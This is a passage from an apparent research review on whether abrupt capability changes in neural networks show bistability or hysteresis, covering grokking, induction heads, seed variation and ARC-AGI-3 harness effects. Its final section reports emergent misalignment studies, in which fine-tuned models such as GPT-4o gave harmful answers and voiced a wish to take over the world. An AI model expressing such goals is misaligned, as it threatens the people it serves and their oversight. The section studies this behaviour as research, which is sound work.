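Smooth growth that starts at different times can produce two peaks, and it could also explain the difference between seeds. Suppose every run learns a task in a quick, smooth climb that is equally likely to begin at any moment. If the average wait is four times the length of training, 22% of runs will have learned the task by the end. The share is 63% if the wait equals the length of training, and 98% if it is a quarter of that length. If the average wait is shorter for larger models, then even though no run ever has two stable states, the share of successful runs will rise gradually with size and the most common score will jump, as Zhao and colleagues found.

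*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports this possibility. It studied Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, with ten runs from different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every run at the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller models had not after 143,000 training steps. The successful runs learned it at widely different points, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Performance rose abruptly within a run, but a run that counts as a failure may not have learned the task yet.

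The obvious check is to train the failed runs for longer. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition and counting models until they stopped improving on data like their training data, so many of the failures may have been permanent. However, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, decreased during training in all four experiments, so a model can stop changing because its adjustments have become tiny, even if it has not settled into a stable state.

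Seeds do not matter this much for every ability. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports how well language models learned certain grammatical constructions, using three seeds for each of 3,264 combinations of construction and training condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the difference exceeded 0.16 in only 10% of combinations. If runs split evenly into two clusters, three runs would include both clusters 75% of the time. So at most about 13% of the combinations could have had an even split with a gap wider than 0.16.

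Less even splits are harder to rule out, because if one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time. This would matter on Zhao and colleagues' question task, where only some of the six-layer models failed. The scale also compresses differences below chance, so a split between 0% and 50% accuracy counts as only 0.07.

### Why a series of models is not one system

Each point on a curve of scores against model size is a separate model, as Wei and colleagues noted under their own graphs. The curve is like a graph that joins the scores of a different child at each age, so it does not trace a single system as a control variable slowly rises. In the cusp model, hysteresis occurs because the ball stays in its valley while the landscape changes. But a larger model trained from scratch starts from new random numbers, not from the state where a smaller one finished. Zhao and colleagues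 point out that even the same seed gives unrelated starting points at different sizes.

Model size is not a single control variable either, because developers usually increase computation along with it and often change the data and training methods. Wei and colleagues themselves suggested treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

Even if model size corresponded to b in a cusp, separate models would not show the cusp's jumps in the usual way. Suppose a = 3 and each model's starting X is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each model then settles into the valley on its side of the ridge. The share that reaches the upper valley is 24% at b = −1, 50% at b = 0 and 76% at b = 1. With one model per value of b, the scores might jump anywhere in that range, or switch back and forth. The success rate would rise smoothly if there were hundreds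 of models per value. The gradual rise that Zhao and colleagues found is therefore compatible with two stable states as well as with random waiting times.

### ARC-AGI-3

The comparison is even harder when the models come from different companies. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 62.7%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra as a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do.

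The gain is real, but results from two models tested six months apart are not enough to establish a jump in the sense of the cusp model. Strict scoring could also exaggerate how sudden the gain was. If a game required 100 correct decisions in a row, a model that got each one right 94.8% of the time would finish 0.5% of its games, while one that got each right 99.5% of the time would finish about 61%. This example is only an illustration, because the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how few actions a player uses.

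The score also depends on the test harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra on both, with different settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
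|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same day without any change to the model. But switching harnesses changes the conditions abruptly, like the boy's move to a new school, so this is not a catastrophe either. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

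*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes in the measure, the selection of test items and the prompt, and whether it has a mechanism behind it. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest also checking whether the jump survives a change of harness.

Reasoning effort is closer to a control variable, because it changes the conditions for a single model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses a line to connect one model's scores at different effort levels. On the standard harness, Astra's scores rise by smaller and smaller amounts from low to maximum effort, with no obvious jump. However, its score without any reasoning is twice its score at low effort. With only six settings, a jump between two of them would look the same as a steep climb.

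ARC Prize also reports a pattern closer to bimodality, which it calls "more binary-like". Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But differences in difficulty between levels could produce this pattern. A better test would run the same model hundreds of times on one level, under identical conditions, and check whether the action counts form two clusters.

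## Grokking and other abrupt learning in small networks

In a small network, an experimenter can change one condition in small steps, change it back, and restart training from any saved checkpoint. Each run takes little compute, so the experimenter can do hundreds of them. Hysteresis is therefore much easier to test in small networks than in children or large models. The best-studied abrupt change in small networks is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

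### A late rise in test accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill the gaps in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. They trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near 1,000,000.

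The graph's logarithmic time axis makes the rise look more sudden than it was. The plateau lasted roughly the first tenth of the run, and the climb took most of the rest.

The delay before a network generalizes depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one more percentage point of the table lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which steadily pulls every connection strength towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

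In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and eliminated it on arithmetic. One way to produce it is to start training with very large connection strengths. This changes where the ball starts in the landscape, but the starting point is not a control variable.

### Progress during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 rounds of training. By then it was turning each number into an angle on a circle, adding the angles and reading off the result. It did this at five frequencies, with the numbers from 0 to 112 going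 round the circle a different number of times at each.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the network's error using only the five frequencies, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily while test accuracy was still low. The network first memorised the examples, then built the circular method alongside its memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers through weight decay. Test accuracy rose during this last phase, after the network had learned the method.

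A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes grokking this way. It also notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can explain a rise in accuracy, but nobody could have used it to predict the first such rise.

Hidden progress alone does not rule out a catastrophe, because the state in the cusp model also drifts a little before it jumps. The training procedure provides stronger evidence against one. Nanda and colleagues used every training example at every step, which removed the noise from random sampling, and they kept the data and weight decay fixed. Under those conditions, a network at a stable equilibrium would have stayed there. Theirs kept changing, so the plateau was not a stable state, unless the training algorithm itself was unstable.

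### A step with one stable end state

The two-connection chain showed that a plateau can arise without a valley. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied the same effect in deep linear networks, in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. The second author is the McClelland of the balance scale network. With one hidden layer and suitable starting connections, learning splits into separate components, each a pattern in the input that predicts a pattern in the output. If u is the strength with which the network represents a component, and s is the strength of that relationship in the data, then

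du/dt = 2u(s − u).

With s = 1, this is the chain's equation. Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the component reaches half its final strength at t = 3.5. With u₀ = 0.000001, it gets there at t = 6.9. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time in both cases, as in the chain. A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau without slowing the climb, so the curve looks more like a step.

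Several components can produce several steps. The network learns stronger relationships faster, so if a second component has s = 0.5 and also starts at 0.000001, it reaches half strength at t = 13.1. The first passes 90% at t = 8.0, while the second does not reach 10% until t = 10.9. Between those times the network hardly improves, and an observer could take this for a stage. Yet Saxe and colleagues point out that every minimum of the error surface is at the lowest possible error. The state with u = 0 is a saddle, a point from which error falls in some directions.

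These curves describe a plateau in learning as a whole, whereas grokking also requires good training accuracy during the plateau. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes another solvable model that meets this requirement. The network quickly fits its training examples and approaches a saddle where test accuracy is 50%. The part that generalises then grows along a roughly logistic curve, as u does. The delay occurs even without weight decay, because the useful signal starts out small.

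### Temporary and lasting bimodality

If many runs follow this curve from different starting points, the distribution of their scores will have two peaks for a while, like that of the simulated children. This happens, for example, when s = 1 and the starting strengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³.

| Time | Runs below 10% of final strength | Runs between 10% and 90% | Runs above 90% |
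|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 7 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| 10 | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At t = 7, a third of the runs are in the lowest tenth of the scale and another third are in the highest tenth. By t = 12, the lower peak has disappeared. This bimodality is temporary, so whether it appears depends on when the researcher stops training.

Bimodality lasts when it comes from two stable states. Of the models that started at random positions in the cusp landscape, with a = 3 and b = 0, about 10% are between −1 and 1 after one unit of time, and about 0.5% after two. Without noise, the models then stay in their valleys for as long as the experiment continues.

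Longer training therefore separates the two cases when there is little noise. With more noise, shocks may eventually knock every network out of a real valley too. A researcher could then make a hundred copies of one network on the plateau and continue training each with a different random order of examples. If the plateau is slow growth, all the copies start with the same hidden progress and should leave the plateau at about the same time. If the network is stuck in a valley until a chance shock frees it, the time it has already spent there makes no difference, and the copies should leave at widely scattered times.

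### Ungrokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, predicted that a network could lose an ability it had learned, and then made this happen. The learning curve does not explain why it would. They think of a network as containing two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small connection strengths, and weight decay favours efficient circuits. Each new training example gives the memorising circuit one more item to store, so that circuit, unlike the generalising one, becomes less efficient as the data grow. At some critical amount of data, the two are equally efficient.

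Varma and colleagues ran a simplified simulation of the two circuits, and grokking appeared when the generalising circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. The generalising circuit never grew when they made it less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they let both circuits learn at the same speed.

They trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorising and test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As they had predicted, the amount of data at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay.

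Ungrokking shows that the change is reversible, but hysteresis requires the forward and reverse thresholds to differ. The theory predicts no difference, because it follows the Maxwell convention: the switch comes where the two solutions are equally good, which is at the same amount of data in both directions. But in the experiments, networks starting from random connections reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with around 2,000 training examples, while networks that had already generalised still scored about 0.7 with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore called their critical amount of data "an oversimplified concept".

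The gap is in the right direction for hysteresis, since the networks kept the generalising solution after the data was reduced below the amount needed to find it. Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same small data sets, networks that had once generalised ended with a lower training loss than networks started from random connections, which is what two separate stable states would produce.

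Unfinished training could also produce the gap. In the forward direction, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six settled at middling accuracy, and many others stayed there for millions of rounds before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues expected that longer training would have raised accuracy in many more of the networks. Cutting the examples from 2,000 to 900 reduces the share of the table used for training from 16% to 7%. If each lost percentage point lengthened the wait by 40% to 50%, as on Power and colleagues' table of rearrangements, training for about 20 to 30 times as long would close the gap. The true factor is probably much larger, because the wait grows faster as the data shrink, but the forward threshold clearly depends on how long the researcher trains the networks.

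The reverse direction looks more like a steep slope than a jump. Accuracy after ungrokking changed smoothly with the amount of data, and networks with intermediate amounts settled at intermediate accuracy, so the inaccessibility flag is missing. The two directions also used different networks, because the forward runs started from random connections rather than from a network that had gone back to memorising. A proper test would take an ungrokked network, return the missing examples a few at a time, and repeat the whole sweep more slowly to see whether the gap between the two directions remains.

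### First-order transitions

Physicists call a transition first-order when a system changes from one to the other of two distinct, competing states, as water does when it boils. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived such a transition for two small networks, one of which learned modular addition. Their control variables are the number of training examples, the amount of training noise and the network's width. The theory describes networks that have trained long enough to reach equilibrium, so training time is not a control variable.

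Their landscape describes a single neuron, and its horizontal axis is how closely the neuron's connections match a feature of the task. At first the deepest valley is at zero, where the connections don't match the feature at all. As noise falls or data increase, another valley becomes equally deep. Some neurons then move into it while others stay at zero, as droplets form in a vapour. Eventually only the new valley matters. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several scales on their other task, learning a cubic function. The transition became sharper as the networks grew, and the distribution of connection strengths approached the predicted one.

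The two peaks are in the distribution of neurons within one network, and the network's performance need not jump. In the modular addition model, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to 0.227 and ends at 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30% over that range. The decline begins abruptly but is continuous.

The theory is also little help in understanding hysteresis, because the change begins when the valleys are equally deep. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but their main text describes no experiment that raises and then lowers a control variable. Others doubt that a barrier separates memorising from generalising. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that the number of available states does not collapse on the way from one to the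 other. They compare grokking to the slow settling of glass.

### Weight decay and a third layer

A deep linear network can have two stable states if it has weight decay and enough layers. Take a chain of connections that all have the same strength w, and let the target for their product be 1. With two connections, the error plus the penalty for large weights is

(1 − w²)²/2 + βw²,

where β is the strength of the penalty. With three connections, it is

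(1 − w³)²/2 + 3βw²/2.

Near w = 0, the two-connection formula is roughly ½ − (1 − β)w², so zero is a ridge for any β below 1, and the chain will leave it. With three connections, w³ is too small near zero to reduce the error noticeably, so the penalty makes zero a valley. The three-connection formula also has a second valley when β is below 0.47.

At β = 0.2, the overall strength u = w³ has stable values at 0 and 0.78, with a ridge at 0.008. If β rises slowly, the upper value falls gradually to 0.25, then drops to zero at β = 0.47. Lowering β again does not restore the upper state, because zero remains stable for every positive β. Restoring it requires a shock large enough to carry the chain over the ridge. This is hysteresis with only one forced jump, as in the finger movements.

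The result agrees with *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022), which proves that transitions are continuous in networks with one hidden layer and first-order in deeper ones. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds that deep linear networks learn their components in this way one at a time, strongest first, as the penalty falls. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports similar transitions in a network that recognises handwritten digits, where features appear or disappear as the penalty changes.

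Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for hysteresis directly. Their linear network had three layers of connections and two components to learn. They trained it under a penalty strong enough to remove one component or both, then reduced the penalty and continued training. For comparison, they trained networks with random starting connections under the same reduced penalty.

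| Starting point | Time until both components were learned |
|---|---|
| Random connections | about 10 epochs |
| One component missing | about 5,500 epochs |
| Both components missing | more than 10,000 epochs |

The three cases had the same conditions and differed only in their history, so this is the closest thing to a hysteresis experiment in the research on grokking. But a long delay could also come from starting very close to a saddle. To show that noise carried the network over a barrier, Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate. A higher rate makes training noisier, and barrier theory predicts that the logarithm of the delay rises linearly with the inverse of the rate. A linear fit explained 99.1% of the variance.

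That figure is not decisive evidence of a barrier, because a lower learning rate also slows everything down. If there were no barrier and the wait were proportional to the inverse of the learning rate, a straight line through the same five learning rates would still explain 91% of the variation. Changing the number of examples per step would be a cleaner test, because it changes the noise without changing the speed.

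The reported settings also need checking. The text gives the reduced penalty as 0.32, but the graph's caption gives 0.03. According to Ersoy and Wiesner's equation, the two valleys for the weaker component are equally deep at 0.295, so at 0.32 the network would have been leaving the deeper valley for the shallower one. They also say in one place that their slow sweep raised the penalty and in another that it lowered it. They show only one curve, so readers cannot compare the two directions.

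An earlier paper, *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023), proves that training on random samples of the data can make such a network lose a component but never regain one, which makes the upward escapes more puzzling. The three-connection chain suggests why the network can't regain one. The adjustment to each connection is multiplied by the strengths of the other two, so the noise also disappears as all three approach zero.

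Even if Ersoy and Wiesner are right about their own networks, their mechanism does not explain ordinary grokking well. Grokking normally begins from random connections, and their networks that started that way were never trapped. Nanda's and Varma's networks also grokked while using all the training data at every step, so there was no random sampling to produce the noise that is supposed to carry a network over the barrier.

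### Does the change sharpen with size?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, borrowed a test from physics. A true phase transition looks smooth in a small physical system but sharpens without limit as the system grows, whereas a change that is merely steep stops sharpening. They treated the modulus of the addition task as the system's size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control variable. The behaviour variable was how strongly a network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns. They trained 50 replicates in each condition.

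The change sharpened as the modulus grew, and stayed at a training-data share of about 40%. The largest variance between replicates also grew. Over six moduli from 149 to 397, a curve that grows without limit fitted this variance better than one that levels off, by 16.8 AIC points. Bi and colleagues conclude that a smooth change is unlikely, although they tested only one formula for it.

Bi and colleagues did not find two peaks. Near the threshold, the replicates for the two largest moduli formed a single cluster, and they leave open which kind of transition this is. Some transitions in physics are continuous, meaning that fluctuations become very large but two states never coexist, so evidence for a transition in the physicist's sense does not by itself show bistability.

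Bi and colleagues' threshold may also depend on how long they trained their networks, which was 40,000 steps. Nanda's networks generalised with 30% of the table, and some of Varma's did so with about 16% after millions of rounds. The designs differed, but some of the networks below Bi and colleagues' threshold may have generalised with longer training.

### Warning signs before grokking

Some researchers have looked for signals that precede the rise in test accuracy. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) followed 13 networks that learned to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. Twelve grokked, and in 11 of those a measure of the loss landscape's curvature rose first. At the lowest learning rate, it rose before 3% of the time to grokking had passed. But *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that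 such signals could not be used to predict which tasks a network would grok. Ecologists had the same problem with false alarms when they used rising variance as a warning sign.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) claims to find a pattern consistent with critical slowing down. It measures how widely a network's internal activity is spread. This spread falls towards a threshold before grokking, and the time remaining before grokking was proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 1.65. The formula explained 54% of the variance in 1,428 measurements from only ten seeds.

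However, the formula implies that the measure falls faster and faster as it nears the threshold, because when half the distance is left, less than a third of the time is left. Critical slowing down concerns recovery time instead.

Researchers could measure that in a small network by nudging its connections at a checkpoint and continuing training. On the plateau of the linear network with one hidden layer, a nudge in the right direction would grow, so raising u from 0.000001 to 0.001 would make the rise come 3.5 units of time earlier. In the three-connection chain at β = 0.2, raising u from 0 to 0.005 would have no lasting effect, but raising it to 0.01 would make u climb to 0.78.

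## Abrupt changes during language model training

Because pretraining a language model is expensive, researchers usually save checkpoints during a single run and examine them afterwards. Each run of the Pythia models, for example, has 154 checkpoints: one before training begins, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Testing does not change a checkpoint, as it may change a child, so researchers can ask the same checkpoint thousands of questions and come back later with new ones. The main limit is the gap between checkpoints, like the gap between test sessions in the studies of children.

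### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the appearance of induction heads, a type of attention head that copies from earlier text. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) to the current one. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more probable when "Mrs" appears again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies that token.

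*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. At first the difference was below 0.15 nats (natural-log units). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window in models with more than one layer. One-layer models never formed them and gained little from a longer text.

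Some predictions got worse in this window, which shows that the models had changed their method. On the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book, they got better at predicting the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, the models lost almost all the benefit of a longer text.

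The rise looks abrupt partly because it takes up only 1% to 2% of a large model's training. The rise and the wait before it each lasted about 2.5 billion tokens. In the two-connection chain, which has no second valley to jump from, the rise took less than two thirds as long as the plateau. The comparison is rough, but an induction head resembles that chain because it works with a second head, and neither is much use until the other works.

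Olsson and colleagues observed a fast rise over training time and none of the other flags. They trained each model only once and did not try to reverse the change. They also altered the architecture by letting each attention head blend the information it uses to find a token with the same information for the preceding token, so that one head could do what otherwise takes two. With this blend, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it earlier. Switching architectures is an abrupt change, but an experimenter could make the blend a control variable by fixing it at a series of values between 0 and 1.

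In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the length of the training texts, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time. In their simplified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions, and only three of these account for the emergence. Three dimensions are few enough to search for a second stable state, though a longer wait is not evidence that one exists.

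*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) adds evidence about what the new heads replace. On an artificial task, the loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. After that, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Those heads had helped reduce the loss earlier in training, so the network had reorganised itself. This does not show that the old and new methods were ever stable under the same conditions.

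### Syntax in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examines how BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, picks up grammar. During training, some of its attention heads come to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues scored checkpoints on how often these links matched the grammar of a sentence. In runs with three different seeds, the score rose sharply at about the same point, during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

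Chen and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, but they locate each one where the slope of a curve increases most from one interval to the next. Any accelerating curve has such a point, so the method identifies when the curve accelerates but doesn't test whether it jumps. The changes appeared on continuous measures too, so strict scoring is unlikely to have caused them.

They then added a penalty during training for attention between grammatically linked words, and varied its strength. A negative penalty rewards such attention. The strength is a proper control variable. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

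| Grammatical attention | Loss | Score on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

A brief penalty did no harm. But the loss also dropped steeply under the penalty, at about step 6,000, and when Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on well past that point, the spike in grammatical attention never appeared, even after they removed the penalty. They infer that the model had adopted another strategy that prevented it from learning the grammatical one. Because the models were now training under identical conditions, the difference between them depended only on their history, much as in systems with hysteresis.

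The evidence does not establish that there are two stable states. As Chen and colleagues lengthened the penalty period, the later spike shrank gradually until no clear spike remained. With two stable states, a single run should either switch or not, although averaging three runs could hide such a split. Some models may also have needed more time, since the comparisons were made either at step 100,000 or 50,000 steps after the penalty ended. The main experiments also covered only one direction. To complete the loop, researchers would have to take a model that already had grammatical attention, raise the penalty gradually until it lost this attention, and then lower the penalty again.

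Models ended up worse on every measure when the penalty was removed during the early drop in the loss than when it was removed before or after. This resembles divergence of linear response, but it could also come from the steep part of a smooth curve, as could the sensitivity of transitional children to training.

### The local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues knew which ability they were looking for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for stages without choosing an ability in advance. They measured the shape of the loss landscape around each checkpoint. They drew partly on Thom's work, and in a later version they trace the idea of stages in neural networks back to the 1996 study by Raijmakers and colleagues.

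Their measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the region of good connection strengths around a minimum shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, often 1. Suppose a network has one connection w. If the loss is w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A landscape with more flat directions, or flatter ones, is more degenerate and has a lower λ.

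In the cusp model, λ is 1/2 at the bottom of every ordinary valley and falls to 1/4 only at the cusp point, where V = X⁴/4, so it stays at 1/2 during the critical slowing down before a jump. Hoogland and colleagues estimate λ by adding noise to the connections near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. λ is defined only at a minimum, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one, but they report that the estimates were stable.

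The theory behind the measure does predict jumps, for an idealised learner that weighs all possible connection strengths by how well they explain the data. With n training examples, such a learner favours the region with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per example and smaller terms are left out. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A, but a λ that is 10 higher. With 8,000 examples, A is about 19,000 times as probable as B. With 10,000 examples, B is about 2,700 times as probable as A. The balance tips at about 9,100. This is a jump under the Maxwell convention, so the theory predicts no hysteresis. Ordinary training follows a single path and may get stuck, and Hoogland and colleagues present the theory as an analogy.

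They divided training at points where the estimate of λ briefly stopped rising or falling. This gave five stages for a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Uses word position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that record the previous token |
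| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

These stages, unlike Piaget's, are periods of change separated by brief stable moments. Such pauses can occur without separate valleys, as they did in the linear network with one hidden layer. In the language model, the heads that would later do the copying began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably.

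Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its input. It too went through five stages, and in two of them it got worse at handling unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. They found similar stages with other random seeds, but did not vary a control variable to look for a jump or try to reverse a stage. The study is evidence of the order and timing of the stages, but it did not test any of the eight flags.

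### Fifty pretraining runs

Repeated pretraining runs could show two of the flags, divergence and anomalous variance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to look for both by adding 45 runs to the five existing Pythia runs, which gives ten seeds for each of the five model sizes that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

Accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, close to the start of Olsson and colleagues' window. Runs of the same model size reached similar final accuracy, except for two of the ten largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues identified these two because their scores lay more than two standard deviations from the average. Chance alone should put a handful of the 200 scores (50 runs on four tasks) that far out, but these were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. They may have fallen into another stable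 state, or training may simply have become unstable.

Individual answers diverged more than overall scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with different seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early agreement may mean only that all the models began with the same wrong answers. The later divergence also differs from the kind in the cusp model, because changing the seed gave each run unrelated starting connections and a different order of training data.

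The timing of changes is more useful. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the connection strengths at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Finding distinct states proves little, as with latent class analysis. But in the 14-million-parameter models, the first change of state came at step 5,000 on average, with a spread of only 700 steps. In the 160-million-parameter models, it came at step 2,000 in every run. If the models had been escaping from a valley at random, the spread would have been about as large as the average.

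The largest models do show such a spread. Even without the two failed runs, their first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. This could be a sign of random escapes, but it could also come from the method, because the two failed runs affected the scale used to measure all ten. Those two runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy fell, which might be an early warning, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

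### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can repeat training with less computation if they fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that it wished to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

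The same year, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting, where fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to the network, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner's group traced the transition. At each training step, they compared the direction from the add-on's current state to its state five steps earlier with the direction to its state five steps later. The cosine between these directions is −1 if training is moving in a straight line, because they are opposite, and +1 if it has just reversed course. Turner and colleagues found a sharp turn around the time the model became misaligned.

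Rao and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a data set of risky financial advice. They saw a turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers. In later phases of training the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

A sharp change in a model's output may also have little to do with harmfulness. Arnold and Lörch (2025) analysed such a change using order parameters, which in physics are quantities that show which state a system is in. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A jump in the overall output therefore cannot be used to date when misalignment began.

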